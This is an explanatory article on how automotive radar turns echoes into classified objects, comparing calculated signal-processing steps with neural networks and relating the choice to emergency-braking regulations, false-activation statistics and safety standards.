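# Signal processing and deep learning in the classification of automotive radar returns

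## How an automotive radar turns echoes into classified objects

Automotive radar sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes to measure how far away objects are, how fast they approach and in which direction they lie. *Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning* (Rebut, Ouaknine et al., 2021) dates the first production models to the late 1990s and calls radar the most affordable sensor for adaptive cruise control, blind-spot detection and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent. Radar works in darkness, fog and rain, and it measures speed directly. However, according to *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Guan et al., 2023), it produces only a few points on a pedestrian and a small number on a car, too few to trace the shape of either.

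For most of this history, engineers have used a fixed chain of formulas to turn echoes into objects, leaving only the last step, naming the object, to a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neural networks can now name objects with far less help from an engineer. They can also replace single steps earlier in the chain, or take in the radar signal and output classified objects. Whether they should replace the formulas depends largely on what information each calculated step discards, because later steps cannot recover it.

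### Chirps and raw samples

Almost every radar on the road uses frequency-modulated continuous waves (FMCW), according to the overview *Signal Processing Challenges in Automotive Radar* (2025). The transmitter sends a chirp, a signal whose frequency climbs steadily, for instance from 77 to 79 gigahertz. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the outgoing and incoming signals and keeps the difference between their frequencies. Echoes from more distant objects arrive later and produce a larger difference, so the radar can calculate an object's distance from it.

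*DeepHybrid* (Cozma, Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes work at the car-parts supplier Bosch with a prototype radar that has a carrier frequency of 76.5 GHz and a bandwidth (the range of frequencies it covers) of 850 MHz, and takes 16 milliseconds to make one complete measurement, or frame. If a radar of this kind sends 256 chirps in the 16 milliseconds, it sends one every 62.5 microseconds, and it might take 512 samples of each. An echo from 50 metres away takes a third of a microsecond to make the round trip. The chirp rises by about 4.5 MHz in that time, so the mixer outputs a signal at that frequency, which a modest converter can digitise. Rival modulation schemes need converters about as fast as the full bandwidth, and the 2025 overview gives the easier hardware as the main reason for FMCW's popularity.

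This stage outputs the raw samples, a table of 512 by 256 numbers for each receiving antenna. It discards little, and engineers choose what it discards. A filter removes the signal that leaks straight from transmitter to receiver, and echoes from beyond the maximum range fall outside the band that the converter captures.

### The range-Doppler spectrum

A Fourier transform splits a signal into the frequencies it contains. The processor runs one along the 512 samples of each chirp, and every echo produces a peak whose position gives the object's distance. A second transform across the 256 chirps finds the velocity by measuring how quickly the phase of the echo (its position within the wave cycle) changes. An object approaching at one metre per second comes only 0.06 millimetres closer between one chirp and the next, which is far too little to move the peak but shifts the phase by about 11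 degrees.

The result is the range-Doppler spectrum, a grid of signal strength by distance and radial velocity, where "radial" means along the line between radar and object. Two echoes at different distances show up as separate peaks only if their frequencies differ by at least one full cycle over the length of a chirp. Working that condition back to a distance gives the range resolution:

Δr = c / 2B

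Here c is the speed of light and B the bandwidth. Applying the same condition to the phase over a whole frame gives the velocity resolution, with λ for the wavelength and T for the duration of the frame:

Δv = λ / 2T

A bandwidth of 850 MHz gives a range resolution of 0.18 metres. At 76.5 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so a measurement time of 16 milliseconds gives a velocity resolution of 0.12 metres per second, or about 0.4 kilometres per hour. Both figures hold for a standard sequence of identical chirps. The radar of Cozma and colleagues instead shifts each chirp slightly in frequency from the one before, which lowers the data rate and the computing load but means that each axis of the spectrum mixes range and velocity. The steps after the spectrum is computed work the same way for both kinds of sequence.

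The number of samples sets the limits of the grid. In the example, the grid reaches 90 metres and covers velocities up to about 16 metres per second (56 km/h) in either direction. The measured velocity of a faster object wraps around to a wrong value. Designers can raise the velocity limit with shorter chirps, but this involves trade-offs elsewhere in the design.

The transforms lose no information, since an inverse transform would recover the raw samples. Engineers usually taper the samples first, which suppresses the false ripples beside a strong peak but widens the peak a little.

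### CFAR and the first large loss

A grid of 512 by 256 has 131,072 cells, and nearly all of them contain noise or clutter, the unwanted echoes from the road and its surroundings. The processor adds up the spectra from the antennas to make echoes stand out, computes the power in each cell, and then has to pick out the cells that contain echoes from objects of interest.

A fixed threshold separates echoes from noise poorly because the noise level changes. In an example from MathWorks' *Constant False-Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detectors*, a threshold that lets through one noise cell in a thousand lets through fourteen in a thousand once the noise variance doubles. Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection sets a separate threshold for each cell by estimating the noise from nearby cells and multiplying that estimate by some factor. The estimate leaves out the cells directly next to the one under test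 because a strong echo spills into them. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives a typical layout, with 56 cells for the estimate around an excluded block of 25.

The simplest version, cell averaging, takes the mean of N neighbouring cells and multiplies it by a factor α. If the noise power follows an exponential distribution, as it does for ordinary receiver noise, a noise cell exceeds α times the mean of N others with probability (1 + α/N)^(−N). Setting this equal to the false-alarm probability P that the engineer will accept, and solving for α, gives

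α = N (P^(−1/N) − 1)

For 32 neighbours and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, α is 17.3, or 12.4 decibels, which matches the value in *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983). A cell has to be about seventeen times as strong as its surroundings to count as a reflection. If the true noise level were known, a factor of 13.8 would be enough. The difference arises because the noise is estimated from only 32 cells, and it shrinks as N grows. Rohling's table gives 21.9 for 16 cells and 15.4 for 64.

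With these settings, noise in the example spectrum causes about 0.13 false detections per frame, or roughly two per second for a radar that measures fifteen times a second. The threshold also suppresses weak echoes from real objects. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*, report that designers of safety functions use lower thresholds, of 10 decibels or less, to miss fewer objects. By the formula above, lowering the threshold from 12.4 to 10 decibels raises the number of false detections in the example from 0.13 to about 22 per frame, which later steps have to remove.

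Averaging can also miss one or both of two objects that lie close together, because each raises the noise estimate for the other and so raises the threshold. Rohling's ordered-statistic CFAR instead sorts the neighbouring cells by strength and uses one value from the list, for instance the 24th of 32, so a single strong neighbour hardly changes the estimate. In uniform noise, this method loses about half a decibel of sensitivity. In a MathWorks simulation of a weak target near one with three times its amplitude, cell averaging never detected the weak target, while ordered-statistic CFAR detected it in 58% of trials. Cozma and colleagues use the ordered-statistic method. Both methods still assume a noise distribution, which echoes from a street full of guard rails and parked cars may not follow.

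CFAR reduces a whole spectrum to a list of reflections, each with a range, a velocity and a strength. It discards every cell under the threshold, which is by far the largest loss of data in the chain. Song, Paek and Kong (2026) object in *STAR* that CFAR tests each cell by its strength alone, whereas recognising an object in three dimensions depends on the arrangement of many responses, some of them weak.

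### Direction of arrival, the weak dimension

An echo that comes from the side reaches one antenna slightly before the next, and the delay appears as a difference in phase. For antennas a distance d apart and an object at angle θ, the phase difference is 2πd sin θ / λ. The processor reads the phases at a detected cell across all antennas and solves for the angle. Of the two angles, older radars measure only azimuth, the horizontal one. Newer "4D" radars also have antennas arranged vertically, so they measure elevation, the vertical angle, as well as range, velocity and azimuth.

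The classical chain estimates angles only for cells that passed CFAR, which greatly reduces computation. Estimating angles for every cell produces a radar tensor, the spectrum extended by one or two angle axes. Rebut and colleagues report that this takes 498 billion operations for a high-definition radar with steps of 0.2 degrees in azimuth and eleven elevations. After estimating the angles, the classical chain discards the antenna phases, and with them any faint second echo in the same cell that the estimate did not resolve.

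Automotive radar resolves angle less finely than range or velocity. Range resolution improves with more bandwidth and velocity resolution with a longer measurement, but finer angular resolution requires a wider row of antennas. *High-Resolution Imaging Algorithms for Automotive Radar* (Yuan, Fioranelli and Yarovoy, 2025) notes that cost and packaging size limit that width. For N antennas spaced half a wavelength apart, the resolution straight ahead is about 2/N radians. Radars increase N by using several transmitters, because each pair of a transmitter and a receiver acts as one "virtual" antenna. Three transmitters and four receivers make twelve virtual antennas, which give a resolution of about 9.5 degrees. At a distance of 50 metres, that is more than 8 metres, or over two lane widths, while the same radar can separate objects 0.18 metres apart in range.

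According to the 2025 overview, an angular resolution of half a degree requires about 200 antenna elements, which would form a row nearly 40 centimetres long at half-wavelength spacing. Algorithms such as MUSIC can achieve finer resolution with the same array, but in their traditional form they need many independent measurements of an unchanging scene, and a moving car usually gets only one. Zhou and colleagues put the resolution of current 4D radars at about one degree both horizontally and vertically, which is almost 90 centimetres at 50 metres.

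A radar's limited ability to separate objects by angle often does not matter, because objects at different distances or speeds already sit in different cells of the spectrum. Stationary objects ahead are harder to separate. For a car driving at 72 km/h, everything that stands still within about six degrees of straight ahead has the same radial velocity to within 0.12 metres per second. At 50 metres, this range of angles extends more than five metres to either side. A stopped car and a sign next to it at the same distance therefore fall into the same cell, and the radar can separate them only by angle. A radar that cannot measure elevation has the same difficulty with a bridge over the road and a vehicle standing underneath.

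### Radar cross-section, grouping and tracking

An echo's strength is of little use for identifying an object until the processor has corrected it for distance. The wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, and the same object at twice the distance returns a sixteenth as much. Dividing out this loss and the antenna's gain in the object's direction leaves the radar cross-section (RCS), a measure of how strongly the object itself reflects, given in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm). Zhou and colleagues cite measurements of 2 to 3 dBsm on average for pedestrians and bicycles, around 10 for ordinary cars and around 20 for large vehicles. By those figures, a pedestrian at 25 metres returns an echo about three times as strong as a car at 50 metres, so raw strength would mislead a classifier. RCS also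 varies with the object's material and the side that faces the radar, so a single value is weak evidence of what the object is.

The processor now has a point cloud, all the reflections of one frame, and must decide which of them belong together. A common method is the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, which joins points that lie densely together and treats isolated points as outliers. Cozma and colleagues use a simpler rule that converts range and angle to ground coordinates and assigns reflections by position. Tracking then links the groups from frame to frame. It usually relies on a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object should be next and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. This bridges frames in which the radar missed the object and removes groups that appear only once. Clustering and tracking remove most of the noise peaks that CFAR let through, but they can also remove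 a real object that returned only one or two reflections.

In *Automotive Radar Signal Processing*, Engels, Heidenreich and colleagues describe a practical processing chain that ends in a list of targets, with real data from a series-production sensor. According to Zhou and colleagues, commercial radars output only a point cloud or a list of tracked objects, and only the manufacturer can change the processing inside.

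### Classification

The last step assigns each object a class. In the Bosch work, the classes are car, pedestrian, two-wheeler and overridable, which means an object that a car can safely drive over, such as a drinks can.

A classical classifier receives handcrafted features, which are quantities an engineer chose to compute from the object's reflections or its part of the spectrum, such as its extent, mean RCS, and spread of velocities. The velocity spread matters because legs and wheels move at different speeds from the body they belong to, an effect called micro-Doppler. The classifier receives no information about the object that these features do not capture.

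Cozma and colleagues go back to the spectrum instead. Their program cuts out a rectangular patch around the cell of every reflection that belongs to the object. It combines the patches, centres them on the strongest peak, limits the result to 32 by 32 cells and rescales the values to between 0 and 1. With cells of 0.18 metres and 0.12 metres per second, a crop of that size would cover 5.6 metres and nearly 4 metres per second, enough for the length of a car and some of the motion of its parts. A neural network then computes a probability for each class from the crop and the RCS values of up to 30 reflections.

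The crop recovers some of the information lost at CFAR, because it includes the weak cells next to each reflection that the threshold rejected. If CFAR misses an object entirely, there is no crop, and the network receives no data on that object.

### Three meanings of "end-to-end"

Papers about radar and driving use "end-to-end" in different senses, so a claim made in one sense can be mistaken for a claim in another. Cozma and colleagues use it for training in which a network learns its own features instead of using hand-designed ones. The network's input may still be a crop chosen by signal processing, as in their system, which uses formulas for all detection, angle estimation and grouping. Such a system is a hybrid pipeline, meaning that it combines calculated and learned steps.

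Rebut and colleagues use "end-to-end object detection" to mean a single network that takes in radar data before any threshold is applied and outputs objects. "Full-chain learning" is a clearer name for this. Song and colleagues use "end-to-end" in much the same way, since they train a learned replacement for CFAR jointly with the detectors that use its output. *DeeperRadar* (2026) extends the term to training that also shapes the antenna design.

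In the car industry, the phrase more often refers to a system that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Arguments for or against such systems do not settle how a radar should find and classify objects, because a car could use full-chain learning to find pedestrians and still brake by a short written rule. The current debate in radar is between full-chain learning and the hybrid pipeline.

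### The open question and the ladder of options

Cozma and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "still an open question" how best to combine radar signal processing with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to classify objects. Their rule was to use signal processing "for tasks where good signal models exist", such as detecting reflections, and deep learning where such models are missing, as in telling a cyclist from a pedestrian. The rule is attractive, though people can disagree about when a signal model is good enough.

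The options form a ladder. Each rung up hands the network data from an earlier point in the chain and leaves less to formulas.

| Option | What formulas still compute | What the classifier or network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted features | The whole chain, plus the features | A short list of numbers per object |
| Learned features on reflections | Everything up to the point cloud, sometimes grouping too | Reflections with position, velocity and RCS |
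| Learned features on cropped spectra | Everything up to the point cloud, and usually grouping | A piece of the spectrum around each object or reflection |
| Networks on whole tensors | Fourier transforms, often including angle | The full spectrum or tensor, without a threshold |
| Networks on raw samples | Little or nothing | The digitised receiver signal |

Handcrafted features need little computing, and an engineer can inspect each of them. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which Scheiner and colleagues started with 98 features and removed the least useful ones step by step. Range and velocity features mattered most, while angle and shape features were usually removed, probably because the sensor's angular resolution was so low.

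Networks that take radar reflections as input use designs developed for laser scanning, which produces far denser point clouds, so they work poorly on the sparse clouds from ordinary radar. Zhou and colleagues report a comparison in which a network that worked directly on the points did far worse than one that first collected points over time into a map of the surroundings. But collecting points takes time, and Cozma and colleagues add that moving objects are hard to fit into such a map. 4D radars ease the problem by producing denser clouds, but the network still receives only the reflections that pass the CFAR detector.

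Cozma and colleagues classify cropped spectra, and they got better test-track results when they added RCS values to the crop. An earlier system, RTCNet, cuts a small cube of the radar tensor around each reflection and classifies the cubes before any grouping. Zhou and colleagues note that the CFAR detector limits RTCNet's performance, and the same limit applies to any system that crops around reflections.

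Networks that take the whole tensor avoid that limit but must process much more data. Rebut and colleagues calculated that an existing tensor network, used with a high-definition radar, would need 450 megabytes of input per frame and 45 billion operations for just one of eleven elevations. That is about eleven times as many operations as ResNet-50, a standard image network, needs for a small picture. By their account, the input would not fit on even the largest computer built into cars. Their own network, FFT-RadNet, therefore takes the range-Doppler spectra of all receiving antennas and learns to recover the angles itself. An unthresholded input also keeps all the noise and clutter, as Yao and colleagues point out, so the network has to learn to reject them, which CFAR does with one formula.

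Networks that take raw samples as input skip even the Fourier transforms. According to Yao and colleagues, this saves computation and keeps everything the radar received, but neighbouring raw samples have no spatial relation to each other, and collecting them requires a developer's kit because ordinary radars do not output them. *RAVEN* (2026), which presents a network for this kind of input, warns that averaging the antenna channels too early can collapse them into a single beam and lose the angle, which is encoded only in the phase differences between the channels.

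Networks that work on raw samples can still draw on conventional signal processing. ADCNet, one of the best known, has signal-processing blocks inside it, according to *DeeperRadar*, and it learned in part by imitating radar tensors that conventional processing had computed beforehand. Its builders used this knowledge in the network's design and training instead of running the conventional processing as a separate step in the car.

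Some recent work spans more than one level of processing. Song and colleagues' network scores every cell of a radar tensor by how much it helps later detection, then outputs the best cells as a point cloud. It replaces CFAR but keeps the same output format, so existing point-cloud detectors can train on its output without design changes.

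## What emergency braking requires of a radar classifier

The choice between these options matters most for automatic emergency braking, where an object's class can determine whether the car brakes. The system may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for a drinks can that the car could have driven over and be hit from behind. Regulators test for both errors, but far more thoroughly for the missed pedestrian.

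### Two errors and one threshold

A classifier typically outputs a probability for each class, and the braking function has to turn these numbers into a yes or a no. Let p be the probability that the object is something the car must not hit, M the harm of hitting it and F the harm of a needless stop. Braking does less expected harm than driving on if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives the threshold

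p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a pedestrian is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the probability that an object is a pedestrian reaches about 1%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9%. These thresholds are useful only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the objects it assigns a probability of 1% really is a pedestrian.

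Lowering the threshold makes the car brake for more of the pedestrians who return a faint or odd echo, but also for more of the cans and steel plates that return the same sort of echo. With a given classifier and input, an engineer can only reduce one error by increasing the other. Finer angular resolution or a longer look at the object can reduce both, but a longer look leaves less distance to stop, and eventually too little. If the car also has a camera and brakes only when camera and radar agree, a false alarm from one sensor alone does not trigger braking, but a miss by either sensor prevents it.

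Some of a classifier's mistakes don't affect braking. With the four classes used by Cozma and colleagues, a car labelled as a two-wheeler still triggers braking, but a pedestrian labelled as overridable does not, and a can labelled as a car causes a false activation. Overall accuracy weights these mistakes equally, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can behave quite differently in a braking system.

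### What the US standard tests

The most demanding legal requirements are American. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, usually called FMVSS 127, applies to cars, vans and pickups of up to 4,536 kilograms. Their brakes must act automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The track tests cover a narrower range:

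| Test | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead driving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Day, and one variant also at night |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
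| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The car passes a test only if it doesn't touch the target. Carmakers asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the US standard, to accept, for example, five successes in seven runs, but NHTSA (2024) refused. A car that avoids contact in 90% of runs would pass a five-out-of-seven rule 97% of the time. Even a car that avoids contact in 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred runs without touching the target.

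The adult standing in the lane is an especially hard case for radar. The mannequin faces away from the car and its legs don't move, so it produces no micro-Doppler for a classifier to use.

Two further tests check for false activation. In both, the car drives at 80 km/h towards something harmless, and automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports objected that passengers would notice braking at 0.25 g and that it could confuse or distract the driver. The limit applies only to peak deceleration, so a car could brake at just under 0.25 g for a full second and lose almost 9 km/h.

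In one of these tests, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. To a radar that doesn't measure elevation, the plate is stationary metal in the middle of the lane. In the other test, the car passes between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. This is close to a worst case for radar because both cars are at the same distance and equally far to the side, so their echoes fall into the same cells of the spectrum, and only the angle shows that the lane between them is free. The radar with twelve virtual antennas described earlier can separate the centres of two ordinary cars in this position from about 38 metres, but their inner sides only from 27 metres. At 80 km/h, the car has to decide whether to brake for a real obstacle when it is about 35 metres away. A 4D radar with a resolution of one degree could separate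 the two cars from more than 200 metres.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which introduced the standard, explains that the agency chose these two situations because it had seen false activations in both and expected them to be difficult. It also describes the tests as "only a baseline" that cannot rule out false activations elsewhere. Volkswagen wanted to drop the tests because it said they had no real-world equivalent, while the Center for Auto Safety wanted a third at a railway crossing, but NHTSA kept the original two. Since carmakers know the dimensions of the plate in advance, a learned classifier could pass by recognising this one plate and still fail on other metal in the road.

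The tests leave out much of ordinary driving. They take place on a dry track, never in rain, fog or smoke. The car never drives under a bridge, gantry or overhead sign, and apart from the test objects nothing stands within 7.4 metres of its path on either side. The duty to brake at speeds of up to 145 km/h applies under the same conditions. The tests therefore omit both fog and rain, in which radar works, and bridges, which it might confuse with stopped vehicles.

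### The dispute over false braking and the deadline

Carmakers argued that the no-contact rule would cause false activations, since a car that must never touch the target has to brake earlier and on weaker evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, submitted a simulation of the hidden-child test in which a compliant car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could react. Honda commented that detecting pedestrians under low beams was beyond the reliable range of its cameras and would lead to excessive false activations. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

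NHTSA replied that these concerns were largely speculative, because the petitioners had no data on how much false braking would increase. Its own analysis also found too little data to quantify false activations, and assumed that they would stay as frequent as they were. NHTSA pointed out that the benefits of the rule were 17 to 21 times its costs, which left room for some additional rear-end crashes, and that it could order recalls of cars that brake for no reason. It did quantify the harm of allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians, which would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and one more death each year. The agency's decision may well be right, but because it rests on an assumption about false braking, it gives the designer of a classifier no figure for how much false braking is acceptable.

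On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. As evidence, its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble "consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios", but gives no numbers. NHTSA also asked the public for performance data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking, which nobody could produce in 2024.

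In NHTSA's night tests of six model year 2023 cars, all six avoided a standing pedestrian with high beams on, but only three did with low beams. Four avoided a pedestrian walking along the lane with high beams, and one did with low beams. The tests measured whole cars, which mostly find pedestrians with a camera, rather than radar classifiers. If anything, the results suggest that a radar classifier would help most at night with low beams, because radar doesn't depend on headlights.

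Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that carmakers already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also opposes any weakening of the requirements. That 90% covers very different systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, announced on 2 December 2026 that carmakers had met the last goal of a voluntary commitment from 2016. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the system had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car can meet that standard and still hit the vehicle in front, although many current models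 do much better.

The 2029 date stands for now. Carmakers also challenged the rule in court, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case is on hold.

### UN rules and Euro NCAP

Europe, Japan and many other countries apply UN vehicle regulations instead. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* took effect on 22 January 2020 and covers emergency braking in cars and vans. The European Union has required all new cars to brake automatically for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

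The UN rule is more lenient than the American one about missed obstacles. It tests cars only up to 60 km/h, and from that speed a car may still hit a stationary car at up to 35 km/h. It also allows a limited share of failed runs. Its requirements on false activation, however, are broader in one respect. The American rule sets two track tests with a fixed limit, while the UN rule lists harmless traffic situations, and the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that the system doesn't brake in them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, a record of the rule's amendments, shows that the UN revised this part in 2021.

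Governments are still working on the UN rules for emergency braking. In September 2025 France submitted a paper on false activation and on how the system should respond to the driver, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*. At the same session Germany proposed work on braking for pedestrians at night, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). A new UN working group on emergency braking first met in April 2026. One draft the group is considering would require a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if there is no time for that.

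Euro NCAP's safety ratings for new cars have no legal force, but carmakers design for its tests because buyers see the results. NHTSA took its lowest test speed, 10 km/h, and the gaps of 12 to 40 metres in its braking-car test from the ranges Euro NCAP uses. A car that touches the target loses points in a Euro NCAP test but would be illegal to sell under FMVSS 127.

### How long the radar has to decide

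The American test with a stopped car shows how much time a classifier gets. The top speed without help from the driver is 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and the test begins 111 metres from the stopped car, 5 seconds before the collision would occur. Braking at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 28 metres at 0.9 g, near the limit of good tyres on the dry test track. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car covers another 6.7 metres first. The classifier must therefore decide by about 35 metres from the stopped car, 1.56 seconds before the collision would occur.

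This leaves 3.44 seconds for observation. A radar that completes one measurement every 50 milliseconds makes about 69 in this time. In general, with a brake delay d and a cycle time c, the number is

N = (5 − d − v / 2a) / c

On a wet road where the tyres allow only 0.5 g of braking, the system would have to decide 57 metres away, after 49 measurements. FMVSS 127 also requires a warning before braking. If the warning came 0.8 seconds before braking, as in the UN draft, the system would have to decide to warn after 53 measurements on the dry track.

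The 69 measurements are also not equally useful, because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance. The echo at 35 metres is about a hundred times as strong as at 111 metres. The example radar described earlier, with a grid that ends at 90 metres, would miss the first second and make about 50 measurements. 80 km/h also exceeds its velocity limit, so the stopped car would seem to be moving away at 33 km/h until the processor resolved the ambiguity.

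The test with the hidden child allows far less time. At 5 km/h, the mannequin takes about 1.6 seconds to get from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the tested car's path. For a car approaching at 50 km/h to stop short of the child, the decision to brake must come 1.1 seconds before the collision would occur, again assuming 0.9 g of deceleration and a delay of 0.3 seconds. That leaves half a second, or ten measurements. The 0.35 seconds from the carmakers' simulation would allow only seven. The child walks across the radar's line of sight, so its body has almost the same radial velocity as the parked cars beside it. A classifier that needs a second of data would be too slow for this test, however accurate it was.

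### From errors per measurement to false braking per kilometre

Test results for radar classifiers usually give accuracy per measurement. The rate of false braking can't be calculated from this figure alone, because errors in successive measurements are not independent. Suppose a classifier mistakes a harmless object, such as a can, for an obstacle in 1% of measurements, and the car brakes only after ten such errors in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability that ten given measurements were all wrong would be 0.01 to the power of ten, and the car would almost never brake for a harmless object.

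A classifier's errors on successive radar measurements of the same object are correlated. The radar measures a can lying on the road twenty times a second, at the same angle and on the same patch of road, so whatever made the can look like a car in one measurement is probably still there in the next. If a classifier misreads one harmless object in a hundred every time and never misreads the others, its accuracy per measurement is 99%, but the car brakes for one harmless object in a hundred. In general, if e is the error probability for a particular harmless object and k is the number of errors in a row that triggers the brakes, the chance of a false activation is the average of e^k over all such objects. This average lies between the k-th power of the mean error and the mean error itself, which for a mean error of 1% and k = 10 means between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻². The accuracy figure alone doesn't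 narrow that range. Engineers also need to know how errors are spread over different objects, which requires testing many of them, since more measurements of the same ones add little.

Harmless objects also vastly outnumber real hazards. According to NHTSA, American police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. Americans drove about 5.2 trillion kilometres that year, or about 2.4 million kilometres per crash. If a car passes one manhole cover, can or bridge per kilometre that could be mistaken for an obstacle, it meets 2.4 million of them for each crash it might prevent. That rate is a guess, and probably a low one. A system that misjudged one harmless object in a million would then brake needlessly two or three times per crash. Emergencies are more common than crashes because most drivers brake in time, but even with ten emergencies per crash, there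 would be about one false activation for every four justified ones.

If false activations occur at random with a rate r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in D kilometres is exp(−rD), which falls to 5% when rD reaches 3.0. A test drive of D kilometres without a false activation therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/D. This is known as the "rule of three". To support a rate below one per million kilometres, a carmaker has to drive three million kilometres without a false activation, which takes 50,000 hours at an average of 60 km/h. If one false activation does occur, the required distance rises to 4.7 million kilometres.

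By the same reasoning, ten runs in which a car does not brake for NHTSA's steel plate are compatible with a car that brakes for one plate in four on average. The rule also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads customers drive on and that the software stays the same. Strictly speaking, if a carmaker retrains its classifier, the kilometres driven before then do not count towards the new system.

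Recordings can solve part of this problem. Engineers can run the new version on old recordings and count its false activations, because until the car brakes, its approach to a harmless object doesn't depend on what the new software would have decided. The recordings must contain the input that the changed part needs. For a network on raw samples, the example radar, with 512 by 256 values for each of four receiving antennas, would produce about 20 megabytes per second at two bytes per value, or nearly four petabytes over 50,000 hours. Small crops of the spectrum, with one byte per cell and thirty objects per measurement, take up about 3% of that, but they can't be used to test a change to the CFAR detector that chose them.

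### What the safety standards ask of a learned component

Three international standards shape how carmakers argue that an emergency braking system is safe. None prescribes an architecture or a minimum accuracy for a neural network.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the possible hazards and rate each by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. They then assign one of four integrity levels, from A to D, or none if ordinary quality management is enough. Unwanted hard braking usually gets a higher rating than a failure to brake, because the driver can still use the pedal when the system fails to brake. The standard therefore tends to push designers towards fewer false activations, while the no-contact rule pushes the other way. At level D, dangerous random hardware faults must occur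 less than once in a hundred million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of components. A learned classifier has no such known rates, and proving the same figure by driving at 60 km/h would take 18 billion kilometres.

For software, ISO 26262 relies on written requirements, reviews and tests that exercise every part of the code. This suits CFAR well, because an engineer can specify a false-alarm probability, derive the threshold factor from it and check the program against the formula. A neural network's code is short and repetitive, so a few inputs may exercise all of it without showing that the millions of learned weights are right.

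A classifier may mistake a can for a car even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case as "safety of the intended functionality". It requires a search for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a particular plate or bridge, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations that nobody thought of. Test-driving statistics help provide that evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance for components that use artificial intelligence. It calls for safety requirements specific to the learned component, control over how developers collect, check and separate their data, and a documented argument that ties the evidence together and continues after the car is on sale. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among its drafters than a full standard.

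A hybrid pipeline looks easier to defend under these standards. Conventional methods apply to most of the chain, and the learned part has a narrow task with a defined input and output. Engineers can collect data more systematically for naming one object than for finding everything in a scene. When the car brakes for a drink can, they can check each step to find whether the angle, the grouping or the class was wrong. They can also add written rules around the network, such as one that ignores anything a 4D radar measures at a height of six metres.

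Advocates of full-chain learning can answer that this makes the calculated steps easier to verify without making the car safer. Whether the car brakes still depends on the class the network assigns, so the safety argument depends on the network's error rate on rare objects, and measuring that rate takes as many kilometres as before. The calculated steps can also fail. A CFAR detector that works as specified can discard the weak echo of a child beside a parked car, which is an insufficiency under ISO 21448. Tuning one step can also degrade the next, since a network trained on the output of one CFAR threshold may do worse when an engineer changes that threshold.

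The hybrid has an advantage under ISO 26262, and its faults are easier to trace. Under ISO 21448, it needs the same evidence as the full-chain network, which would have the stronger case if its makers could show that it missed clearly fewer pedestrians at the same rate of false braking. A carmaker could also run a calculated chain alongside the full-chain network as a check, but both would depend on the same antennas, so an echo that misleads one may mislead the other. The carmaker would also have to choose whether the car brakes when either one detects an obstacle, which reduces missed obstacles, or only when both do, which reduces false braking.

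## What theory says about which steps to compute and which to learn

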